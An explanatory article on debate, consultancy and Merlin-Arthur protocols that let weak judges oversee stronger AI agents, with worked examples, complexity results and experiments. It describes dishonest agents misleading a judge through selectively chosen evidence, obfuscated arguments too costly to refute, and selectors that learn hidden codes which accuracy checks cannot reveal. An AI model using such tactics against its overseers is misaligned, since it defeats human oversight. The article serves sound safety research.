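# Debate and Consultancy Protocols for Scalable Oversight of Classifiers

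## How two agents can support a classifier

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, such as which digit an image shows, whether a review is favourable, or whether an answer is correct. Debate and consultancy are procedures for helping a classifier that is too weak for its task. They come from scalable oversight, which is research on how people or modest AI systems could supervise AI systems that know more or reason better. In both procedures, a weak classifier called the judge makes the decision, while one or two stronger systems called agents choose what the judge sees and argue for an answer. The agents may be dishonest, so the rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

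A judge can be too weak in two ways. It may be unable to see the whole input, or it may see everything and fail to understand it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate, gives an example of each. In one, the judge must decide whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports a theory of the early universe. In the other, the judge faces a proof thousands of pages long in unfamiliar mathematics. The first kind of weakness is much easier to create in an experiment, because experimenters need only hide most of the input from the judge. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), acknowledges that this approach substitutes agents with extra knowledge for agents with extra ability, and revealed pixels for points made in discussion. The drawback is that a judge can make full use of any pixel it receives but may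 get nothing from a correct argument in mathematics it doesn't know.

### The protocols and their terms

Here, an agent is a model that sees the whole input and chooses what to show and what to claim. The judge decides from what the agents show and claim, and can be a small neural network, a language model or a person. Evidence is a true part of the input an agent reveals, such as a pixel, a cell of an image, an object in a scene or a verbatim quotation. A claim is the class or answer an agent says is correct, and it may be false.

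Much depends on the evidence being true. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. When the evidence is true, an agent arguing for a false claim can mislead only by showing the parts of the input that seem to support it and omitting the rest.

In a debate, two agents with opposed payoffs address the same judge. In the 2018 version, both agents see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks a winner, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Precommitment is the rule that an agent must name its class before any evidence appears. It stops a liar from switching halfway to whichever falsehood the cells shown so far have made plausible. Irving and colleagues base the whole scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which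 they treat as something to test in each setting.

In Irving and colleagues' design, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters have more often assigned one agent the true answer and the other a false one, as Irving and colleagues did in their trial with handwritten digits. They reasoned that if the honest agent beats every possible liar, an agent trained to win would end up honest.

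*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy five years later as a baseline for debate. To measure what the opponent contributes, the study kept the judge and removed one agent. The remaining agent, the consultant, was randomly assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. It was allowed twice as much text and quotation as a single debater, so that a round of consultancy carried as much material as a round of debate. Human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

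Michael and colleagues deliberately used a coin flip to assign the consultant's side because they meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common method of training chatbots, people score a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what scores well. If the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Forcing the consultant to defend falsehoods half the time exposes this danger.

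In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the agent which answer to defend, while in open consultancy the agent chooses. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, described a procedure for questions with two possible answers. The agent picks a side and writes a justification. The judge reads the justification and estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and this estimate is the agent's reward in training. For a new question, the side the trained agent picks is the final answer. Roger argued that open consultancy is the stronger baseline and that researchers testing debate should have to beat it. A researcher who had run experiments with assigned consultancy replied that they had assigned sides by coin flip for the sake of measurement. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it also scores 90%, which makes it hard to see what the protocol contributes.

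Both forms of consultancy remain in use. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), consultants argue for the statement they receive, while in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they generate and defend their own answers. A result "against consultancy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form was used. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both and added an open debate, in which one agent argues for the answer it prefers and the other must argue the opposite.

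In a third family of protocols, the agents have no conflict of interest because they have a shared utility, a single payoff that both receive. For example, *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier in which two such agents take turns selecting objects and naming a class, and the system combines their last claims into one prediction. Turning the agents' evidence and claims into one final class is called aggregation. The judge usually does this in a debate, but a system without a judge needs a rule for it.

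### A 3 that can pass for an 8

An invented example shows how much the payoffs matter. An image of a handwritten 3 is divided into four cells, a, b, c and d, and the only classes are 3 and 8. The judge sees two cells and gives these probabilities.

| Cells shown | Judge's probability of 8 | Judge's probability of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| c and d | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| a and d | 0.60 | 0.40 |
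| b and c | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| a and b | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| b and d | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Cell b could be the one on the left where an 8 would have ink and a 3 has none. A pair favours 3 if it includes b and favours 8 otherwise.

With no agents and two cells picked at random, the judge's probability of 8 averages 2.75/6, or about 0.46, so random evidence slightly favours the truth.

Suppose we add an open consultant whose payoff is the judge's confidence in whatever class it names. Its best case for 3 is b and d, which gives 0.85, and its best case for 8 is a and c, which gives 0.90. It therefore claims 8 and shows a and c, and the judge agrees. The consultant sees the whole image and may correctly represent the digit as a 3, but its payoff doesn't depend on the true class. Even though it can search all the pairs, it does worse than choosing a pair at random would on average.

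In a debate each agent reveals one cell, one arguing for 8 and the other for 3. Suppose the agent for 8 opens. It has to consider the best reply to each opening:

- After a, the reply b leaves 8 at 0.20.
- After b, the reply d leaves it at 0.15.
- After c, the reply b leaves it at 0.25.
- After d, the reply b leaves it at 0.15.

It opens with c, the least bad of these, and the game ends at 0.25. If the agent for 3 opens, it compares the highest number its opponent can reach after each move, which is 0.90 after a or c, 0.65 after d, and 0.25 after b. So it opens with b, and the opponent answers with c, again ending the game at 0.25. The judge picks 3 whichever agent starts. An agent free to choose its class would also pick 3, because it scores 0.75 by defending 3 and only 0.25 by defending 8.

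The debate succeeds because cell b leads the judge to the right answer whichever other cell is shown with it. This would no longer hold if the judge's probability of 8 when shown b and c were 0.70 instead of 0.25. Best play would then lead to c and d, whichever agent starts, and the judge would say 8 with probability 0.65. An opponent is useful to the extent that the input contains a rebuttal this particular judge can read.

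Roger's condition for open consultancy is different. Open consultancy picks the right answer when the most convincing case for the truth beats the most convincing case for the falsehood, and here that condition fails, 0.85 to 0.90. One critic of the post objected to the idea that a case has a fixed strength. The critic pointed out that someone can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who sees only one of them may accept it, but a judge who sees both has to choose. The four cells behave the same way, since cell c strongly supports 8 beside a but barely supports it beside b.

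If the two agents share a payoff instead, the result depends on what the payoff measures. If it is the judge's probability of the true class, they cooperate on b and d, and the judge says 3 with probability 0.85, better than in the debate. If it is the judge's confidence in whichever class it ranks highest, they cooperate on a and c, exactly as the consultant did. Two agents who agree do not check each other. The first payoff also requires the true label, which is available for labelled training examples but not for the inputs where people would want help. On those inputs, the agents can only apply whatever selection habits they learned from the labelled examples.

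The numbers are made up, and other numbers would rank the protocols differently. But *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) reports the same order with real digits and a comparable judge. A consultant at full strength does worse than an average over random cells, and debate does slightly better than that average.

The judge in the example is a fixed judge, meaning that it is trained beforehand on random evidence and left unchanged while the agents optimise against it. Its 0.90 for a and c may be reasonable if the cells were chosen at random, but it is badly wrong if a consultant chose them, because a consultant will also show a and c when the digit is a 3. A protocol-trained judge learns from the evidence the protocol produces and could learn to discount a and c, so findings about one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

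### Whose answer counts

A protocol produces two answers, the judge's and the first agent's, which can differ. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's final class is correct, and selection accuracy is how often the class the first agent commits to is correct.

The random pairs above show that selection accuracy and judge accuracy can differ. Suppose chance picks the cells and an agent chooses only its claim. The agent would claim 3, which averages 0.54 against 0.46 for 8, and it would be right. The judge, seeing one random pair, would say 8 half the time. On this image, selection accuracy is 100% and judge accuracy is 50%.

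Whether selection accuracy or judge accuracy matters depends on how the protocol is used. If it is used to train agents, the judge is needed only during training. Irving and colleagues note that, after training, one can stop once the agents have stated their answers, without running the debate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* treats selection accuracy as the main measure for the same reason. If a person will read the exchange and decide, judge accuracy matters.

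Kenton and colleagues reported judge accuracy for their open protocols. In the online discussion of their paper, Roger questioned this because open consultancy as first described has no judge at the end. Kenton and colleagues replied that they wanted to study the feedback a consultant would receive in training, which is the judge's verdict. Selection accuracy would have added little anyway, because their consultants had not learned to pick the most convincing side. The experimenters counted the runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, so selection accuracy was the model's ordinary score on the questions, which was 88% for those with a source text, 84% for those without and 71% for those with images. Roger also conceded that open consultancy in general can draw out what an agent believes but does not catch the agent's own mistakes.

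Assigned consultancy has no selection accuracy worth reporting, because a coin makes the selection.

### What "checkable" can mean

People also value these protocols for producing something that can be inspected. "Checkable" covers at least three properties, and a system can have the weaker ones without the strongest.

The evidence may be visible. A person can look at cells a and c and confirm that they are parts of the image. Every protocol described so far allows at least this check.

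In the system of Teoh and colleagues, the prediction is meant to depend only on the explanation, not on the rest of the image. This is a form of faithfulness, which means how closely an explanation matches what the classifier computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers built on the same plan, in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor sees only those. By the usual standard, such a system is faithful if the highlighted words were provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg showed that a selector in such a system can still reach its decision from one passage and then highlight a different one, chosen to produce the same verdict. It can also signal the class through the position of the highlights, regardless of what the words mean. They trained a separate model to predict the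 decision from the positions alone, and for one well-known design it was 69% accurate on film reviews, compared with 50% by chance. They noted that this does not prove the predictor used the signal, only that the design does not rule it out.

The consultant with a and c is another example. The judge's answer of 8 follows only from the two visible cells, but the consultant still determined it.

Most people want a check to let a person detect wrong decisions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this for image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods. Some of the methods mark the decisive regions of an image, while others match regions to stored examples. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation, and they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw four predictions for the same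 image, each with its explanation but with the class names hidden, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three of the four methods belong to models designed to base their predictions on the parts they display, so explanations produced after the fact can't alone explain the failure.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, which is different from showing the AI's reasoning. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but checking one is quick, because it is easy to see whether the path crosses a wall. A faulty path does not show that the maze has no exit, however. They sorted 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanation allowed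 this kind of verification. Five did, and only in those five did explanations clearly help the person and the AI together to beat either alone. In three others the pair also beat either alone, but it did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This close fit calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld developed the theory to explain results already published. Still, the theory helps explain the difficulty with the 8. Cells a and c are more like a highlighted phrase than a path through a maze. A person can study them for as long as they like and find nothing wrong, because the error would be visible only in cell b, which the consultant had no reason to show.

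## What theory says about opposed agents and a limited judge

The case for debate began with an analogy to computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require as they grow. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that answers yes-or-no questions in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the agents unlimited computing power and worked out which questions this judge can settle as the agents get more turns.

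### From one argument to many turns

A judge working alone computes H(q), and the questions it can settle form the class P.

Consultancy adds one argument, x. The judge should say yes if some x makes H(q, x) accept, and an agent with unlimited computing power will find such an x whenever one exists. These questions form the class NP, in which a yes has a proof that is quick to check, even if it was hard to find. For example, a seating plan proves that 1,000 guests can sit at three tables with no two enemies together, but if no such plan exists, the consultant may have no short proof of that.

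A two-turn debate adds a reply, y, from the second agent. The judge should say yes if the first agent can give a statement x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. Suppose the question is whether a smaller circuit can compute the same function as a given one. The first agent proposes a smaller circuit, the second looks for an input on which the two circuits differ, and the judge only has to run both on that input.

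Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one such problem.

| Turns | The judge should say yes if | Class |
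|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) accepts | P |
| 1 | there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| n (fixed) | the same pattern holds with n alternating arguments | ΣₙP |
| polynomially many | the same pattern holds, with longer debates for longer questions | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues illustrate the last row with the problem of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Checking one number is quick, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to check. In the debate, the first agent states the total and the count for the lower half, which also fixes its count for the upper half. The second agent picks the half whose count it considers wrong, the first agent splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

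There are six primes below 16. Suppose the first agent claims seven:

- It has to place the extra prime somewhere, so it claims four below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. The opponent picks the upper half.
- It claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The opponent picks 12 to 15, where 13 is the only prime.
- It claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. The opponent picks the second pair.
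- It claims that 15 is prime. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and rules against the first agent.

Four splits are enough for 16 numbers, and n splits for 2ⁿ. The judge checks some additions and a single number. If the first agent had said six, it could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

The result depends on optimal play. The opponent must know the true count in every range, and the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite needs about 2 to the power n/2 steps to compute it, or roughly 10¹⁵ when n is 100. The judge's only weakness is a lack of computing time. When the true answer is no, H rejects every argument a consultant could offer, unlike the judge in the digit example, which accepted cells a and c as proof of an 8. The theorem also allows the designer to choose an H that suits the problem, whereas an experimenter usually has to use whatever judge is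 available. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. Some of the image experiments with protocol-trained judges test the argument.

### When agents can only reveal evidence

The agents in the digit example could uncover cells but could not argue about them. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed this situation in a model they call feature debate. A world is a list of elementary features, such as the pixels of an image, each with a value between 0 and 1. The judge knows how probable each world is but not which one is real. The question is what value a function f of the features takes, also between 0 and 1. For the digit, f could be 1 for an 8 and 0 for a 3.

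Both agents see the whole world and simultaneously give answers, a₁ and a₂. A randomly chosen agent starts, and they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge can check one feature per debate, which is enough to make lying about features a losing move. The judge's final belief, b, is the average of f over all worlds that fit the revealed features. The first agent receives |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and the second receives the negative of that. If b is 0.25, an agent that answered 0 gets 0.5 and an opponent that answered 1 gets −0.5.

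Since the payoffs are opposed, one agent pushes the judge's belief up and the other pushes it down. The agent that moves last has an advantage, so the final belief can depend on the order of play. Kovařík and Carey proved that the optimal answers are exactly those between the final beliefs that the two orders produce. If those beliefs are far apart, some optimal answer must be far from the truth. An experimenter can check for this problem by swapping the order and measuring how much the payoffs change. In the digit example, both orders produced a final belief of 0.25.

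Telling the truth is optimal when f depends on at most N features, because either agent alone can reveal all of them. This guarantee fails with N + 1 relevant features. The error can then reach its maximum of 1 in the worst world, and it can average 1/2 over all worlds.

Parity shows how this happens. Take n independent fair bits and ask whether the number of ones is odd. Suppose the agents have revealed n − 1 of the bits, and let s be 1 if those contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The full parity is s if the last bit is 0 and 1 − s if it is 1. The last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the others are, so the judge's belief that the number of ones is odd is still 1/2, as it was before any bits were revealed.

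If n is N + 1, an agent can keep the judge from learning the answer by revealing only irrelevant features, which leaves its opponent one bit short. The only optimal answer is then 1/2, although the truth is always 0 or 1. One honest agent with all 2N turns could have revealed every bit, so adding an opponent only makes the judge less accurate on this question. If 1s are rare instead of as likely as 0s, the judge does even worse. It expects the unrevealed bits to be 0, so it is confident in its current answer, and each new 1 that an agent reveals flips that answer.

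Other questions are hard for only one side. Suppose the question is whether ten fair bits are all 1, and they are. With five turns, the honest agent can reveal only five of the bits. The opponent reveals nothing relevant, and the judge assigns the true answer a probability of 1/32. A dishonest agent can also stall by revealing a feature that looks like a fatal problem, so that the honest agent must use one or more turns to reveal features that explain it away.

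Kovařík and Carey also identified more favorable cases. If the features are independent pieces of evidence about the class, their effects on the judge's log-odds add up. Each agent then reveals its strongest evidence, the order doesn't matter, and there is a single optimal answer. That answer is wrong only to the extent that one side has more unrevealed evidence than the other. However, their judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, as a fixed judge does. The Merlin-Arthur guarantees in the next section address evidence that an agent selects to mislead.

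Parity becomes easy to judge once the agents can make claims about intermediate results. For 1,024 bits, the first agent writes down the running parity after each bit, and the second points to one step where the first made an error. The judge then reads thirteen bits, ten to identify the step and one each for the running parity before it, the input bit and the running parity after it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that this method works in general. If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, the judge never needs to read more than log₂ s + 3 bits of the input and the debate together. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE and in the slightly larger class PSPACE/poly, which allows the computer some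 fixed advice for each input length. Only the judge has so little to do, since the first agent has to write out the entire computation and the second has to find the mistake in it.

### Errors that are too costly to find

A real agent may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them. A dishonest agent claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both agents can know that the argument is false, but the honest agent would have to factor x to identify a range that contains a factor.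 If it picks a range at random, the dishonest agent can usually defend that range or divide it again.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it undermines the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The honest agent can claim that the argument contains an error somewhere, but a dishonest agent can say the same about a long, valid proof. The tactic also emerged naturally in earlier experiments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that training may lead agents to use it.

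One reply is to restrict the arguments an agent may use. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first agent must write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step with enough patience. The opponent names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. If the full computation takes T steps, the honest agent needs on the order of T log T steps, and it wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. In the example with x, the liar would have to write a line for every possible factor, and there are far too many to write out.

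Human judgements are noisy, so the same paper includes a version in which the agent predicts how people would judge each step. Suppose an agent reviewing research on caffeine and learning excludes a study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of raters would agree. If the opponent disputes this, the judge polls the raters, and the agent wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. Changing the probabilities of the individual judgements by some amount can change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so it stays constant only if K does. With K equal to 1 and the figures printed in the protocol, a disputed step takes about 20 million samples, so the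 theorem describes how the number of judgements grows but doesn't indicate how many would be needed in practice.

Writing out the full argument may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's reasoning can be short while the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. The agents could then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

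In prover-estimator debate, the first agent, the prover, splits its claim into q subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge, and the prover gains or loses in proportion to the estimator's error at each stage.

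Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimator can always find probabilities whose errors the prover can exploit for at most a small average gain, using a limited multiple of the prover's computing effort. However, that multiple rises steeply with the number of subclaims, q, because it contains the factor 2 to the power 3q, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

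An honest prover also needs protection, because an estimator could cast a little doubt on every step of a valid argument. The theorem covers only stable arguments. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. In a proof with 100 steps, all essential, ρ is 100. With d levels of splitting, training needs on the order of ρ to the power d debates to get a useful signal, compared with q to the power d when the opponent picks subclaims at random. The new protocol therefore has no advantage for a chain of essential steps.

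If the prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from the definition of stability. The guarantee concerns selection accuracy, so the judge may still be wrong about individual debates.

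If a conclusion must hold despite some errors anyway, the second agent may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two agents of equal ability, one of which is truthful. A classic theorem shows that a single untrusted agent can convince a judge of any true statement in PSPACE if the judge can ask it many randomly chosen questions, so the NP row of the table applies only to a consultant that speaks once. However, the theorem fails when the computation consults human judgement as a black box, while the 2018 result for debate still holds.

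Chen and colleagues recover the single-agent result for computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change. In their most efficient protocol, the judge checks on the order of 1/ε answers, and the protocol is secure against a dishonest agent with limited computing power. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because the judge must check every answer when the conclusion depends on all of them. An opponent is therefore most useful when a few changed answers could overturn the conclusion. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such conclusions if the judgements are not noisy, but prover-estimator debate would often reject them.

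### Choosing the rule for declaring a winner

In feature debate, the judge reports its belief, which determines the payoffs. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, instead asked which rule a judge should adopt if it is free to choose. In their common-knowledge game, the judge (the paper's "principal") knows the possible scenarios and their probabilities. Each scenario determines what evidence each agent could submit and which agent should win. The agents know which scenario is real, and so know each other's options, but the judge doesn't. The judge publicly commits to a policy that gives each agent's probability of winning for every pair of submissions. The agents then submit simultaneously. In the version where each agent is equally likely to be the one who should win, the policy's error is the probability that the wrong agent wins under optimal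 play.

Their example is a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have more often accompanied rising or falling productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists each submit four examples for their own side, and the politician has time to check only those. Both can easily find four, so the politician can't learn from honest examples alone which side has more support.

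An arbitrary preference solves the problem. If the politician announces a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with more examples is more likely to have suitable ones. Heckett and Conitzer formalize this. One side can form 35,960 sets of four examples and the other only 70. The politician highlights each possible submission for each economist in advance, with a probability of about 0.45%, and flips a coin for every pair of highlighted submissions to decide which would win. A highlighted submission always beats one that isn't highlighted. The better-supported economist will have about 160 highlighted sets, while the other will usually have none. If the other does have one, the better-supported economist almost certainly has a set that beats it. The right side wins at least 99.99% of the time.

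The economist cannot choose the winning set without knowing the opponent's options. When the agents lack this knowledge, Heckett and Conitzer have the judge rank all possible submissions at random, and the agent whose submission ranks higher wins. The wrong side then wins with probability 70/(70 + 35,960), or about 0.2%. This error probability shrinks only in proportion to the advantage in numbers, and they prove that no rule can do fundamentally better in every game of this kind. With common knowledge, it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the advantage.

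Finding an ideal rule is hard in general. A computer can quickly calculate the error of a given policy, but deciding whether an error-free policy exists is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. Even in the small example, the full policy is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. The rules also rely on the correct side having more evidence. In the digit example, three pairs of cells favour each class, so a rule that rewards having more options would be useless there.

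### When the agents have to learn what convinces the judge

So far, the agents have known how the judge decides. In training, they have to learn this from its verdicts, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theoretical work largely left this problem out. They call the judge's decision rule a verifier. It takes an input and a sequence of arguments and returns a class. A verifier validates a hypothesis h, which is a classifier, through debate if, for every input x, h(x) is the only class that the first agent can force the verifier to return whatever the second agent replies. The definition alternates "there is" and "for every" in the same way as the complexity classes.

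The agents know a set of possible verifiers but not which one is the true verifier. In each round they receive an input, the first agent (the Proposer) names a class, and the two agents exchange arguments. They then learn the verdict but never the true class. A round counts as a mistake if the Proposer named the wrong class. In the realisable case, every verdict comes from the true verifier.

Lechner and colleagues first considered agents that cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. For deterministic agents, they found the smallest number of mistakes that any strategy can guarantee not to exceed, which they call the debate learning dimension, d. To calculate d, one considers every way the inputs, arguments and verdicts could unfold and finds how many mistakes an unfavourable environment can force. The calculation must include past mistakes because the agents never find out whether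 they made them.

When the agents are opposed, the number of mistakes depends on their objectives. The second agent, the Responder, loses a round whenever the verdict agrees with the Proposer. If the Proposer is always right and argues perfectly, the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Every strategy therefore has the same worst case, so a Responder that minimises its worst-case loss has no reason to choose one strategy over another. In one example, the Proposer is then wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. If the Responder instead minimises regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the two agents' combined regret.

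Opposed agents can do much worse than cooperative ones, even when they minimise regret. Lechner and colleagues constructed a problem in which the class of every input except one is known in advance, but nobody can predict which opening argument will withstand a reply. Opposed agents can be wrong in half of all rounds of this problem. Cooperative agents make at most one mistake, because a single verdict on the unknown input reveals its class.

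Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperative agents deserves more attention. But rewarding agents for making few mistakes requires knowing the true classes, as the first shared payoff in the digit example did. Without them, a trainer would have to assume that the agents already have the honest motives that debate is supposed to produce.

Even when the agents cooperate, a wrong verdict can lead to many mistakes. If up to k rounds have corrupted verdicts, then on some problems every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomised strategy keeps the expected number below 16kd on any problem with finite d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner receives the labels, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run, so the error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. A learner that receives only verdicts may never get that close to the rate of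 wrong verdicts, even if the judge is rarely wrong.

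## Guarantees that the evidence is informative

When agents and a judge are trained together for accuracy, they can learn a code. Suppose a classifier must tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and every photograph contains both sea and sky. A selector sees the whole photograph and passes one part to the classifier. If training rewards them only for correct answers, the selector can learn to pass sea for boats and sky for islands, and the classifier can learn to answer accordingly. The classifier is then always right without ever seeing a boat or an island.

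Turan gives the probabilities for this example in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*. An original photograph that contains sea shows a boat with probability 0.5, so the sea carries 0 bits of information about the class. When the selector's cut-out shows sea, the probability that the photograph contains a boat is 1, so the sea carries 1 bit, enough to distinguish two equally likely classes. That bit comes entirely from the selector's choice. Measuring accuracy cannot reveal this code, and neither can the usual test of faithfulness, which was also true for the highlighted words that Jacovi and Goldberg examined. The object-based classifier of Teoh and colleagues, whose agents share a payoff, is vulnerable to the same problem.

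Liu, Niu and colleagues (*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, 2025) found signs of such codes in text classifiers. In one review that praised a beer's appearance, the selector highlighted only a full stop, and the predictor still answered "positive". To look for codes, they trained an attacker to pick parts of a text that would make the predictor name the opposite class. If a full stop means "positive", for example, the attacker can pick one from a negative review to make the predictor answer "positive". The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design. Its success rate fell to about 50%, or chance, once they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as noise. The selector's highlights then matched human annotations more closely.

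Another of their experiments is weaker evidence of a code. A selector picked 10% of each text at random, and a predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. But a random selector cannot encode the label in its choices, and the first predictor did not stay this accurate on new texts, which suggests memorisation more than a code.

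### Adding a selector that tries to mislead

The blog post *Interactive Classification 2* explains why a hostile selector can exploit a code based on irrelevant features: a feature that is unrelated to the class must also occur in inputs of the other class, where the selector can find it and show it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) turns this observation into a guarantee. Its classifier has two agents and a judge, with names adapted from the theory of interactive proofs. Merlin selects features that should lead the judge to the true class, and Morgana selects features that should lead it to a wrong one. The judge, Arthur, sees one selection without knowing which agent sent it and may answer "don't know". Chang and colleagues had already added a hostile selector in 2019, but their analysis assumed that features occur independently,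 which is rarely true of words or pixels.

In the boat example, Morgana first exploits the code by showing Arthur the sky from a boat photograph, and Arthur wrongly answers "island". Arthur then learns to decline when it sees only sea or sky. Because the code no longer gets Arthur to classify the photograph, Merlin starts showing the boat or the island itself, which Morgana cannot find in photographs of the other class.

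For images, each agent selects at most k pixels, and Arthur gives a probability to every class and to "don't know". The training objective has two parts:

- Merlin's loss is −log(probability of the true class), given Merlin's pixels.
- Morgana's loss is −log(probability of the true class + probability of "don't know"), given Morgana's pixels.

Merlin minimises its loss and Morgana maximises its own. Arthur minimises (1 − γ) times Merlin's loss plus γ times Morgana's. Wäldchen and colleagues generally set γ above 0.5 to make Arthur cautious.

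In the sea code, γ determines the best probability p for Arthur to give "boat" when it sees sea. Merlin shows sea for boats, which adds (1 − γ)(−log p) to Arthur's loss, and Morgana shows it for islands, which adds γ(−log(1 − p)). The total is smallest when p = 1 − γ. If γ is 0.75, Arthur should give "boat" a probability of 0.25 and can put the rest on "don't know".

Arthur is in much the same position as the judge in assigned consultancy, but trains against both kinds of agent and can decline to answer.

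### From error rates to information

Completeness is how often Arthur names the true class from Merlin's selection. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur name a wrong class. Declining to name a class therefore lowers completeness but not soundness. Experimenters can measure both on test data, but they want to know whether Merlin's features are informative about the class.

Wäldchen and colleagues measure this by precision. Take a feature that Merlin selected from some input, and find all the inputs that contain it. The feature's precision is the share of them that belong to the same class as the original input. The sea has a precision of 0.5. Average precision, P, is the mean over Merlin's selections, and it sets a minimum for the average mutual information between feature and class:

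information ≥ H − h(P), where h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

Here H is the uncertainty about the class before any evidence, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. An average precision of 0.5 guarantees nothing, 0.9 guarantees 0.53 bits and 0.99 guarantees 0.92 bits.

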